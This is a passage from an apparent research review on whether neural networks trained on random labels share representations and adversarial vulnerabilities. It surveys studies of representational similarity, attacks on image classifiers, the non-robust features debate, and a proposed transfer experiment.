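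3. Give the picture to network B, and compute the KL divergence between the two networks' class probabilities.
4. Repeat this from 100 starting points for each class, and average the results.

For network A, Gu and Tresp used VGG11, a convolutional network. For B, they used a second VGG11 with different starting weights, a deeper VGG13 and a ResNet32. All of the networks fitted their training labels perfectly. With true labels, the divergence was very low for every choice of B, so pictures that A strongly associated with a class had nearly the same effect on B. With random labels, it was high even between the two VGG11 networks, although all the networks had learned the same labels. Adding weight decay or data augmentation to the random-label training didn't change this. When they randomised only some of the labels, the divergence grew with the share randomised.

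This experiment had no untrained group either, and adding one wouldn't by itself give a fair baseline. The KL divergence is large when two networks confidently disagree. Two untrained networks would probably give every class a similar probability, so their divergence could be close to zero even if they had nothing useful in common. Comparing all three groups would require accounting for confidence, for example by counting how often B's highest-scoring class is the same as A's.

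### Labels that are partly random

Other studies randomise only a fraction of the labels. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of identical convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, giving each network in a pair a separate set of 100 to 25,000 images.

They compared the last hidden layers using the same neighbour ranks as information imbalance, the measure described earlier. If representation A says nothing about representation B, every rank is equally likely. Dividing the possible ranks into M bins, with a share pᵢ of the recorded ranks in bin i, gives the conditional copula entropy:

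CCE(A → B) ≈ log M + Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is zero if the ranks are spread evenly, and it rises as neighbours in A become more likely to be neighbours in B.

Separately trained networks were less similar when their labels were noisier, with both small and large training sets. Similarity also dipped near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data.

Umar and Laio explain the dip with a linear network, for which they could calculate the similarity exactly. Each training label is a fixed weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise. SNR is the variance of the true weights divided by the variance of the noise, and α = n/d is the number of training examples per input. Two networks trained on independent data then have weights with correlation

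ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

The threshold is at α = 1, where the fraction in the denominator grows without limit and the correlation falls to zero. There, a network can only just fit its labels, so small variations in the noise change its weights greatly. If the SNR is 1, the correlation is 0.91 with eleven examples per input, 0.5 with two, and 0.17 with half an example per input. Completely random labels have an SNR of zero, so the correlation is zero at any training set size.

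In simulations with a ReLU nonlinearity, similarity again dipped at the threshold but didn't reach zero. When there were more examples than parameters, error on new data was about the same across noise levels, but the similarity between networks still differed, so greater accuracy alone doesn't explain greater similarity.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both networks in a pair started from the same weights, so they still shared whatever training did not change. The experiment shows how noise and sample size affect similarity, but networks with independent starting weights might be less similar in all of these conditions.

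In their earlier study, Umar and colleagues used the opposite design, training networks from different starting weights on the same images with the same noisy labels. They varied network width instead of the number of images, and the hidden layers again became less similar near the threshold. In very wide networks, the hidden layers became nearly equivalent at every noise level tested, but the output scores did not. The remaining difference between the scores depended on how many labels were wrong.

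Width alone could account for much of the similarity, so this recovery may not mean that wide networks learn the same features despite the noise. Wide untrained networks also represent images in almost the same way, and Umar and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers of very wide trained networks come to resemble random ones. Measuring the similarity between pairs of untrained networks at each width would show how much training adds.

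Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, found a similar pattern in predictions. They took the plane through three training images and recorded which class a network assigned to each point on it. With correct labels, two ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights gave the same class at about 84% of the points. They then made 20% of the labels wrong, using the same errors in every run. Networks near the interpolation threshold divided the plane into many small regions that changed from run to run. Very narrow and very wide networks produced fewer regions, and these were much more reproducible.

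However, all three images on each plane shown had correct labels, so we can't tell from these planes whether wide networks also agree around mislabelled images. The networks also had plenty of real structure to agree on, because 80% of the labels were correct. The 20 networks that learned entirely random labels had no such structure, and their answers to new images agreed little more than chance would predict.

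Some researchers assume that networks trained on random labels resemble each other. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark that scores measures of representational similarity. In one of its tests, a measure scores well if it rates networks trained with the same share of random labels as more similar to each other than to networks trained with a different share. But if random-label networks are as different from each other as from true-label networks, an accurate measure will score badly on this test.

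PWCCA scored 0.27 on this test for the language model BERT, where a measure that carried no information would score about 0.29. For a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from ImageNet, PWCCA scored 0.81 and CKA scored 1.00, separating the groups perfectly. These scores don't contradict the results of Morcos and colleagues, because even the noisiest group of image networks had correct labels for about a quarter of its training images. But their comparison seems worth repeating with CKA, which might detect similarities that PWCCA misses.

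### A common axis is not a common direction

In these comparisons, the image networks trained on entirely random labels all shared the same labels. If each network has its own random labels, two networks can rely on the same patterns in the images and still respond to them in unrelated ways. A small linear example illustrates this, though it is a calculation rather than a measurement on real networks.

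Suppose a network with two inputs computes f(x) = w · x and is trained on two images, x₁ = (10, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). The training data matrix has singular values 10 and 1, which measure how much the data vary along the two axes. The images' labels, y₁ and y₂, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network's input gradient is w, so comparing two networks' weights also compares their gradients.

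If we start from zero weights and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error, the weights become proportional to

(10y₁, y₂)

They lie almost entirely along the first axis, because larger inputs produce larger gradients. If we continue until the network fits both labels exactly, the weights become

(y₁/10, y₂)

Now they lie almost entirely along the second axis, because a small input needs a large weight to produce an output of +1 or −1. Likewise, in Umar and Laio's linear analysis, the part of the fitted weights that comes from noise is inversely proportional to the data's singular value along each axis.

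Let S be the covariance of the weights over all possible random labellings in one condition, and S′ the covariance in another. For untrained networks, the variation comes from the random starting weights instead. We can measure how far two conditions concentrate their weights on the same axes with

overlap = tr(SS′) / (tr S · tr S′)

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. After one step, S is proportional to a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1, so the overlap between two such networks is (100² + 1²) / 101² = 0.98. At an exact fit, the entries are 0.01 and 1, which also gives 0.98.

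In this example, the overlap is the average squared cosine between the weights of two networks trained on independent labellings. Squaring removes the sign, so opposite weights count as fully overlapping. The table compares the overlap with the ordinary cosine, which keeps the sign.

| Pair of networks | Axis overlap | Average cosine, independent labellings | Cosine, shared labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
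| Both untrained, with random weights | 0.5 | 0 | does not apply |
| Both after one step from zero | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| Both fitted exactly | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| One after one step, one fitted exactly | 0.02 | 0 | 0.20 |

When two networks are fitted to independent labellings, the cosine between their weights is 0.98 or 1 if their labels for the second image match, and −0.98 or −1 if those labels differ. The labels for the first image determine which of the two values it takes. Both networks are most sensitive to the same pattern, so they share an axis, meaning a line in input space. They don't consistently share a direction along it, because in half of all pairs the pattern raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

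The covariance alignment that Maennel and colleagues proved concerns axes, so two networks can both satisfy it without their input gradients agreeing in sign. Similarly, Umar and Laio derive their formula by assuming that the two datasets vary along the same axes, yet the correlation is zero when the labels are pure noise.

When the two networks in the example are fitted to the same labels, they have identical weights, because only one set of weights fits both labels. Real networks have far more weights than they need, so many different sets of weights fit the same labels, and a network's starting weights affect which set it reaches. This is why the networks of Morcos and colleagues could agree on every training image but differ in their later layers and on new images.

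The last row of the table also shows why we should compare networks at a similar stage of training. Even with the same labels, a network that has taken one step and one that has fitted its data have weights about 79 degrees apart. Real training often ends between these extremes, and random-label networks usually take longer to fit their data than true-label ones. A low overlap between the two kinds of network could therefore come partly from differences in how far each has fitted the data along each axis.

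Representation measures such as CKA can miss the difference between sharing an axis and sharing a direction along it. In a wide first layer, some neurons respond positively to a pattern and others negatively, and CKA ignores these signs. If two networks' first-layer weights have the same covariance, their CKA in that layer is therefore near 1, even if the pattern raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

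## Adversarial vulnerability when the labels mean nothing

Several groups have attacked networks trained on random labels, and these networks seem to be at least as easy to fool as ordinary ones. But each group made and tested its perturbations on the same network, so none measured transfer. BenShmuel's study of the first training steps comes closest to a direct test because it compares two networks, but both learned correct labels.

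### Attacks on a single network

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST with shuffled labels until it fitted every training image. They then attacked the training images with FGSM and measured the adversarial error, which is the drop in accuracy that the attack causes. For small perturbations, the error followed a power law:

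adversarial error ≈ A · ε^B

The exponent B was 1.2 for this network, so doubling the perturbation multiplied the error by about 2.3. Models trained on the correct labels of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had exponents between 0.9 and 1.3 under FGSM and similar attacks. A linear model also followed this pattern.

Cubuk and colleagues explain this with the gap between a network's two highest class scores. A small attack of size ε closes the gap at a roughly steady rate γ, so it succeeds on images whose gap is below γε. If small gaps are spread evenly, so that gaps near 0.01 are about as common as gaps near 0.02, the share of these images grows in proportion to ε, which gives an exponent of about 1. The researchers showed that independent random scores have this property and found nearly the same distribution of small gaps in trained networks.

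The shared exponent is therefore weak evidence about transfer, because two networks with unrelated scores would also have exponents near 1, even if perturbations made on one had no special effect on the other. The exponent also doesn't reflect A, which determines how many images a network misclassifies under an attack of a given size.

In the same study, Cubuk and colleagues added a term to the loss that widened the gaps between scores. This protected the network against direct attacks but gave no significant protection against transferred attacks, which were made without access to it.

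Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared networks by how much of the data is vulnerable. They called a validation image critical if a search could find a way to change the network's answer without changing any pixel value by more than 0.3 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. They counted any change of answer, whether or not the original answer was right, so the measure also works for random-label networks.

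On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network trained on random labels had many more critical images, meaning images whose predicted class a small perturbation can change, than one trained on true labels. The share rose gradually during training and then levelled off. When Arpit and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels, networks with noisier labels had more critical images. These networks learned the real patterns first, and their share of critical images rose sharply as they then fitted the random labels. So memorising labels seems to make a network more vulnerable than learning real patterns does.

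Random-label networks are also more sensitive to input changes that haven't been optimised to fool them. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) measured the size of the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each class probability changes with each pixel value. They trained many pairs of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, one on true labels and the other on random labels. When both networks in a pair fitted their labels perfectly, the random-label network consistently had a larger average Jacobian on test images.

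A more sensitive network changes its prediction more often under any perturbation, including random noise and perturbations made on an unrelated network. The raw transfer rate could therefore be higher between random-label networks than between true-label ones, even if the random-label networks' gradients were less aligned.

Theoretical work also supports a link between memorisation and vulnerability. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) uses simple models and experiments to show that memorised label noise can make a network vulnerable even when its accuracy on new images is high. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting uniformly random label noise guarantees vulnerability once the training set is large enough. Roughly, each mislabelled image that a network fits creates a point in input space where the network gives the wrong answer, and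 with enough of these points, most new images are close to one. The second paper's experiments suggest that naturally occurring labelling errors do less harm than uniform noise.

### One perturbation for many images

Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, tested a more demanding attack that uses one perturbation for a whole batch of images and tries to move each image to its own randomly chosen class. For example, the same change of pixels might have to make the network classify a cat as a truck and a ship as a frog.

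Fort trained one ResNet-50 on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and another on a fixed random permutation of them. He then optimised a single perturbation for 128 images over 500 steps. At a given perturbation strength, the random-label network was easier to attack, and the perturbation moved more images to their chosen target classes at once.

A rough calculation suggests what this could mean. Suppose that N regions with confident answers surround each image, and that a perturbation lands in one of them at random. With C classes, it hits all the chosen targets on n images with probability (1/C)ⁿ. An attacker who can search through N regions can therefore expect to succeed on up to about

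n ≈ log N / log C

images. With ten classes, a successful attack on 100 images would imply about 10¹⁰⁰ regions around each image. By this estimate, a random-label network divides the space around an image into more regions than a true-label network does, which fits with the larger number of critical images that Arpit and colleagues found.

As with untrained networks, however, a perturbation that fools one network on many images can fail on a second, whose regions might be in quite different places.

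Another of Fort's experiments came closer to testing shared vulnerability. He trained ten small networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and attacked the average output of groups of them. One perturbation could move fewer images to their targets as the group grew. A perturbation has to affect several networks in compatible ways to change their average. Repeating this with groups of random-label networks would provide some evidence about what they share, although the attacker would still be using the gradients of every network in the group.

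### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel trained two deep, fully connected networks to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 images. The networks had independent starting weights and received the images in different orders, so their first batches differed. After each step, BenShmuel computed the average angle between the two networks' adversarial directions over more than 100 test images.

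The average angle was close to 90 degrees before training and below 40 degrees after one step. Both networks were still at 50% accuracy at that point. One began to improve only at the third step, and the other at the tenth. For comparison, the smallest angle among 100,000 pairs of random directions with the same number of dimensions was 85.3 degrees.

An angle of 40 degrees has a cosine of 0.77, so if the gradients point the same way, a small perturbation computed on one network should be about 77% as effective on the other as a direct attack of equal length. This is an estimate, because BenShmuel measured angles rather than attack success.

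The effect also appeared in convolutional networks, between a shallow and a deep fully connected network, and in a VGG11 trained to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet photographs. It was strongest when the two networks had similar training settings.

BenShmuel attributes the alignment to the first layer. After one step of ordinary gradient descent on different batches of 30 images, the changes to two neurons' incoming weights were on average 73 to 76 degrees apart, whether they were in the same network or different ones. Unrelated directions would be about 89 degrees apart. If the step is large enough, these changes outweigh the random starting weights. The first-layer weights in both networks then lean towards similar directions, and so do the input gradients, which are combinations of those weights.

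We can see why random starting weights don't prevent this in a network with one hidden layer and two classes. Let aⱼ be the outgoing weight of neuron j, and let rᵢ be the amount by which the loss calls for a higher output on image xᵢ. This amount is positive for one class and negative for the other. A gradient step with learning rate η changes the neuron's incoming weights by an amount proportional to

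η · aⱼ · Σᵢ rᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over the images in the batch that activate the neuron. In the input gradient, aⱼ multiplies these incoming weights again. The change therefore contains aⱼ², which is positive whatever sign the random weight had. Added up over all the neurons that are on for the new image, the change in the input gradient is proportional to

Σᵢ cᵢrᵢxᵢ, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

So the first step makes each network more sensitive along a weighted sum of one class's images minus a weighted sum of the other's.

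Summing over many neurons also explains how changes 74 degrees apart can lead to gradients less than 40 degrees apart. Suppose we take ten changes of equal length from each network, and any two of the twenty are 74 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.28). The two networks' sums are then only about 38 degrees apart, because the part that all the changes share accumulates while the unrelated parts mostly cancel.

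### Why Adam and the learning rate matter

Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is often very small at the start. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its size. At the first step, this estimate equals the size of the gradient itself, so the change is approximately

−η · sign(gradient)

Every weight with a nonzero gradient therefore moves by about η, however small the gradient is.

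For a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, this step can be very large. One common initialisation draws each first-layer weight uniformly between −1/√3,072 and 1/√3,072, which gives a typical size of about 0.010. A single Adam step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes every weight by about the typical starting size. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the change is about 1% of that size. BenShmuel also saw early alignment with ordinary gradient descent, but it was weaker and needed a higher learning rate.

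The early alignment may have lasting effects. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs converged to about the same accuracy, but the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions still differed greatly from one pair to the other at the end of training. The result was similar for cats and dogs. BenShmuel suggests that strong early alignment pushes the two networks towards similar solutions.

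This doesn't show that the first steps caused the later difference, because the learning rate affected every step of training. A better test would use the high rate for only the first few steps and then continue both pairs at the same lower rate. If the difference remained, the early steps would be a much more likely cause.

### Would random labels have the same effect?

BenShmuel argues that early transferability doesn't depend on a network's ability to learn, and that it might occur even when the classes don't differ meaningfully or the images are random noise. But all the experiments used real classes with correct labels. After one training step, the networks' accuracy was still at chance, but the labels had already determined which images the step added and which it subtracted, so testing a network at chance accuracy isn't equivalent to testing one trained on random labels.

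With true labels, the sum each network computes in its first training step contains the real difference between the average cat and the average dog, which is the same for both networks, and a chance difference that depends on which pictures are in the batch. The real difference aligns the networks in a consistent direction. The chance difference tends to lie along the axes on which images vary most, such as overall brightness, but is equally likely to point either way along them.

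Random labels remove the real difference between the classes and leave only the chance one. After one training step, two networks could then both be sensitive to brightness, with one treating brighter images as more cat-like and the other as more dog-like. They would share an axis but not a direction along it, as in the alignment Maennel and colleagues proved.

BenShmuel's measurements can't distinguish these cases because they discard the sign of the cosine. BenShmuel replaced each angle a that was above 90 degrees with 180 − a. If half of all network pairs had gradients 40 degrees apart and the other half 140 degrees apart, the reported average would be 40 degrees, although the average cosine would be zero. At 140 degrees, a perturbation that raises one network's loss on the correct label lowers the other's. BenShmuel converted the angles between the first-layer changes in the same way.

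Folding alone could make two networks look aligned. Suppose that 30% of the variance among images lies along one axis, which is plausible for small photographs, and that the rest is spread thinly over thousands of others. If we give the images in two separate batches random signs and add up each batch, the angle between the two sums would average about 80 degrees with folding and 90 degrees without it. So a folded angle well below 89 degrees can arise from labels that mean nothing, even when the networks have no consistent direction in common.

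If every pixel value is independent noise with mean zero, the images have no common axis, so the sums from two separate batches are almost perpendicular. The proposed mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect early alignment on separate batches of such images, though it could produce folded alignment for photographs with random labels.

If the two networks used separate batches, sharing a random labelling would make no difference at the first step. They would have no labelled example in common, and the label of one image is unrelated to the label of another. A consistent direction could emerge only after both had trained on some of the same images.

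There is some evidence that training on the same random labels affects different networks in similar ways early in training. Arpit and colleagues trained a fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 different initializations, and recorded how often each training image was misclassified. With random labels, the error rates varied between images more than chance would predict, though much less than with real labels. When the images were noise, chance accounted for the variation. The researchers took this as a sign that networks trained on random labels use patterns shared between images. But they didn't compare gradients, and two networks can misclassify the same images without being vulnerable to the same perturbations.

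### A proof that also covers arbitrary labels

A similar sum of labelled images appears in a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks at the end of training (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022, *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*). The m training images fall into two classes, with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and each image has d pixel values and Euclidean norm √d. The theorem describes the networks that gradient descent approaches with infinitesimally small steps as the loss goes to zero.

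For any such network f, there is a perturbation

z = η · Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

with η > 0, such that f(x − z) ≤ −1 for every training image labelled +1, and f(x + z) ≥ 1 for every training image labelled −1. One perturbation, with its sign chosen to suit the class, therefore changes the network's answer on the entire training set. If neither class is very small, its length relative to an image is at most a constant times 1/√m.

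The perturbation's direction depends on the images and labels, but not on the network's width or starting weights. Vardi and colleagues connect this to transfer, since the same perturbation fools every two-layer network that training might reach on that dataset. They also prove that other networks can fit the same labels and resist much larger perturbations. Fitting the data therefore doesn't require this vulnerability, which comes from the solutions gradient descent tends to find.

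The theorem requires only that each class contain enough images, which random labels almost always provide. It therefore applies to networks trained on random labels, even though those labels have nothing to do with the images. Its consequences differ between shared and independent labellings.

With a shared labelling, both networks have the same sum Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the same perturbation fools both. With independent labellings, the second network has labels y′ᵢ and a different sum. If the images are exactly perpendicular, the cosine between the two sums is

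(1/m) · Σᵢ yᵢy′ᵢ

This averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√m, or about 0.03 for 1,000 images. Under the conditions the proof relies on, each network's input gradient is a combination of training images, and each image's coefficient has the sign of its label. To a first approximation, the first network's perturbation therefore typically affects the second network only about 3% as much as an equally long step along the second network's own gradient would. In this idealised setting, fitting the same images doesn't produce much transfer unless the labels match.

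Photographs are far from this setting, however. The theorem requires

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(M + 1))

where M is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between two different training images. With d = 3,072, exactly perpendicular images allow a training set of 1,024. If some pair of images has a cosine of just 0.1, the limit falls to three images. Vardi and colleagues extend the result to larger datasets if only a limited number of images lie exactly at the network's margin. In experiments, the same kind of perturbation also changed the answer on almost every training example when there were far more examples than input dimensions.

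The proof covers only training images, while a test of shared features should use new ones. Photographs also vary mostly along a few axes, unlike perpendicular images. Networks trained on independent labellings might therefore share more on photographs than the calculation suggests.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured adversarial transfer between two networks trained on random labels, whether the labels are shared or independent. A fairly small experiment could measure this and compare it with transfer between untrained networks and between networks trained on true labels.

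Suppose we draw 20 sets of starting weights for one architecture and four random labellings of the CIFAR-10 training images. We train five networks on each random labelling, using each set of starting weights once, and train another 20 networks from the same starting weights on the true labels. This gives four groups of pairs:

| Group | Which networks to pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | any two sets of starting weights | 190 |
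| Independent labellings | two random-label networks with different labellings | 150 |
| Shared labelling | two random-label networks with the same labelling | 40 |
| True labels | any two true-label networks | 190 |

Both kinds of random-label pair come from the same 20 networks, so differences in architecture, training time or weight scale can't easily explain a difference between the two kinds. Using four labellings also guards against an unusual labelling skewing the result. Pairs that share a network aren't independent, so uncertainty estimates should treat the network, not the pair, as the unit of sampling.

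For the reasons given earlier, the comparisons should use held-out images and count changed answers rather than wrong ones. We would perturb each image to try to change network A's current answer, then give the same perturbed image to network B. The margin, which is the score of a network's current answer minus its highest other score, is useful here. Its gradient also remains informative when a network is so confident that the gradient of its loss almost vanishes.

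Let drop_B(δ) be the average amount by which perturbation δ lowers B's margin. If δ_A and δ_B are the perturbations made on the two networks, and n is random noise of the same size, then

relative effect(A→B) = [drop_B(δ_A) − drop_B(n)] / [drop_B(δ_B) − drop_B(n)]

A score of 0 means the transferred perturbation has no more effect than noise, and a score of 1 means it works as well as a direct attack on B. Multiplying all of B's outputs by a constant doesn't change the score. The division also accounts for the greater sensitivity of random-label networks. How often B's answer changes is still worth reporting, because a perturbation can lower the margin without changing the answer.

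Earlier papers have used similar controls. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) compared transferred perturbations with random ones on MNIST. Neural networks resisted the random perturbations but not those made on other neural networks. Perturbations made on support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random ones did. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare targets with different robustness by dividing the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the target. They also warn that a budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to cause errors in unrelated networks, and use 4/255 for their main test.

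Another of their controls, testing only images that every network classifies correctly before the attack, wouldn't work here. Two unrelated random-label networks, each right on 10% of new images, would both be right on only about 100 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In a larger group, all the networks would be right on almost none.

The experiment should also record the signed cosine between the two networks' gradients. Mądry and colleagues examined both gradients and transfer between separately initialised networks. After adversarial training, the gradients were much less correlated and fewer transferred attacks succeeded. Measuring both in random-label networks would help show whether any transfer comes from aligned gradients or from something that happens farther from the original image.

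Whether two networks' gradients agree can depend on which gradients we compare. With independent labellings, the score for "cat" in one network has no particular connection with the score for "cat" in the other. The gradients of these scores can point in opposite directions even when the same perturbation changes both networks' answers, as in the earlier example of swapped output names. In such cases, the gradients of the margins point the same way.

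Networks with independent labellings could therefore share vulnerabilities if they rely on the same axis and their decision boundaries lie in similar places along it. The cosine between margin gradients can detect this in all four groups. The cosine between class scores would add information for the shared and true labellings, where each class means the same thing in both networks.

Repeating the measurements after one step, ten steps and one epoch, and at matched levels of training loss, would connect the results with BenShmuel's. For the first step, giving both networks the same batch in one version and separate batches in another would show how much of any alignment comes from training on the same labelled images. Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Fort ran all of his experiments on a single graphics processor in hours.

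## Why adversarial examples transfer

Explanations of transfer usually concern networks trained on true labels, since those are the ones people attack. Each attributes transfer to something these networks share, such as the patterns they rely on, the shape of the functions they compute, or the first steps of their training. Training on random labels removes some of these shared factors but not others, so explanations that make the same predictions for ordinary networks can make different ones for random-label networks.

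### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to patterns that really do help to classify images. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

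E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker changes each image in the worst allowed way:

E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test. A faint texture might be one if it is common in pictures of cats but changing the pixels' brightness by a few levels can erase it.

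"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" attributes transfer to useful non-robust features in photographs. On this account, ordinary training picks up any feature that lowers the loss, and two networks trained on the same kind of data pick up similar ones, so a perturbation that reverses such a feature misleads both networks.

To test the first two premises, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features were supposed to predict the right class:

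1. Train an ordinary network on correct labels.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that maps each class to another.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

A perturbed picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, so the label "cat" seems like a mistake. But the new networks trained on these pictures and labels learned to recognise real cats.

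| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target classes from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The version with random targets is almost the same as random-label training. The labels are unrelated to what the images show, and without the perturbations a network would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the increase to 63.3% therefore comes from the perturbations.

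The fixed rule is a harder test because the images' visible content consistently predicts the wrong class. A network that relied only on that content would call every real dog a cat and get almost nothing right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%.

The third premise, that different networks learn similar non-robust features, bears most directly on transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had perturbed using a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled ordinary networks with the same five architectures. The adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the perturbed images.

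This fits the premise, since a design that tends to pick up the ResNet-50's non-robust features should do both. But five designs are very few for a correlation, and some other similarity to ResNet-50 could raise both numbers.

### Objections and replies

The perturbed images might also contain faint traces of robust features. When an attack makes a dog look like a cat to a network, it may add a barely visible hint of a cat's outline. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target experiment. This weakens the claim that the accuracy there came entirely from non-robust features. The fixed-rule experiment is less affected, because the strong robust features in each image point to a wrong class and should overwhelm a faint trace of the right one.

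Another objection is that the second network may be reconstructing the first from many examples labelled with its answers. In the exchange published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be copying the first one's weights. They added that if it is copying the first network's features, the objection is equivalent to their own hypothesis.

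Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features at all. His method, as Crawford and colleagues describe it, lowers two losses at once:

L(A(x), target class) + L(ensemble(x), original class)

The first term pushes network A towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps a group of separately trained networks at the right one. The resulting perturbations fool A and hardly affect the others. When Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on images with these perturbations, test accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with the fixed rule, so the networks learned nothing useful about real photographs from them.

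Ilyas and colleagues say this result supports their view, because networks trained on the perturbations that did not transfer also did not learn to classify unperturbed data. They accept that other kinds of adversarial example exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a network vulnerable. Nakkiran's result rules out the stronger claim that every adversarial example exploits a property of the data, so vulnerability and transfer need separate explanations.

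The proportion of each kind depends on the size of the perturbation. Crawford and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and passed each successful adversarial example to four more networks, trained the same way from different starting weights. They averaged the four outputs and measured how far the perturbation had moved this average, using a distance based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They divided this by the typical distance between two unaltered images from the original and target classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation moved the average output about as far as a real change of class would, and a score near 0 means it hardly moved the output at all.

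| Largest change to a pixel value | Successful examples that score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

With the smallest budget, most successful attacks exploited weaknesses specific to one network. At 8/255, nearly all successful attacks also clearly affected the other networks. Transfer may therefore rise with perturbation size partly because the attack exploits different weaknesses, not only because the same perturbation becomes stronger.

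Ordinary adversarial examples also withstand cropping, rotating or recolouring better than those designed not to transfer. Ordinary examples at 16/255 kept their target class 95.1% of the time, while the others kept it 3.9% of the time and usually reverted to their original class. Crawford and colleagues had used the same alterations to augment the training data, so the network had learned to recognise real features despite them. Random-label networks usually train without augmentation, so this test would not separate the two kinds as well for them.

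### What random labels remove

If the labels are independent of the images, then for every feature

E[y · f(x)] = E[y] · E[f(x)] = 0

because each feature has mean zero. No feature is useful, so there are no useful non-robust features. If non-robust features in this sense were the only cause of transfer, perturbations shouldn't transfer between random-label networks on new images any better than between untrained ones.

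A finite training set contains chance correlations. With 50,000 images and two classes, a feature's average product with random labels is typically about 0.0045 rather than zero, and a network can combine many such correlations to fit its labels. Two networks trained on the same images with the same random labels could therefore learn some of the same brittle patterns, even though these predict nothing about new images. If each network's labels are drawn independently, the chance correlations differ.

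A small example based on Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model, in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, shows what remains. Suppose an image consists of two measurements, A and B. In one class, A averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and B averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the other class both averages are negative. The two measurements are equally informative, and the best linear classifier divides each average by its variance, which gives

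output = 1 · A + 10 · B

The average image of the first class has an output of 2. An attacker can bring this output to zero by lowering B by 0.2 or by lowering A alone by 2. B is the non-robust feature because a much smaller change to it has the same effect, and two networks that learn the task from separate samples will both rely on it with the same sign.

If we assign the labels at random, the network can fit only chance differences between the classes. The weight on B is still typically ten times the weight on A, because B varies less, but its sign is random. Networks trained on independent labellings would therefore share an axis but not necessarily a direction along it, as in the earlier example with two inputs.

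Random labels remove the reason that Ilyas and colleagues give for different networks to share a direction. If adversarial examples still transferred between networks trained on random labels, the shared sensitivity would have to come from something else, such as the variation among the images, the architecture, or accidents in a shared training set.

### Similar geometry

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to networks being nearly linear, which lets many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. Near-linearity can't explain transfer by itself, because wide untrained networks are also nearly linear over the distance an attack moves an input, yet the gradients of different untrained networks point in unrelated directions.

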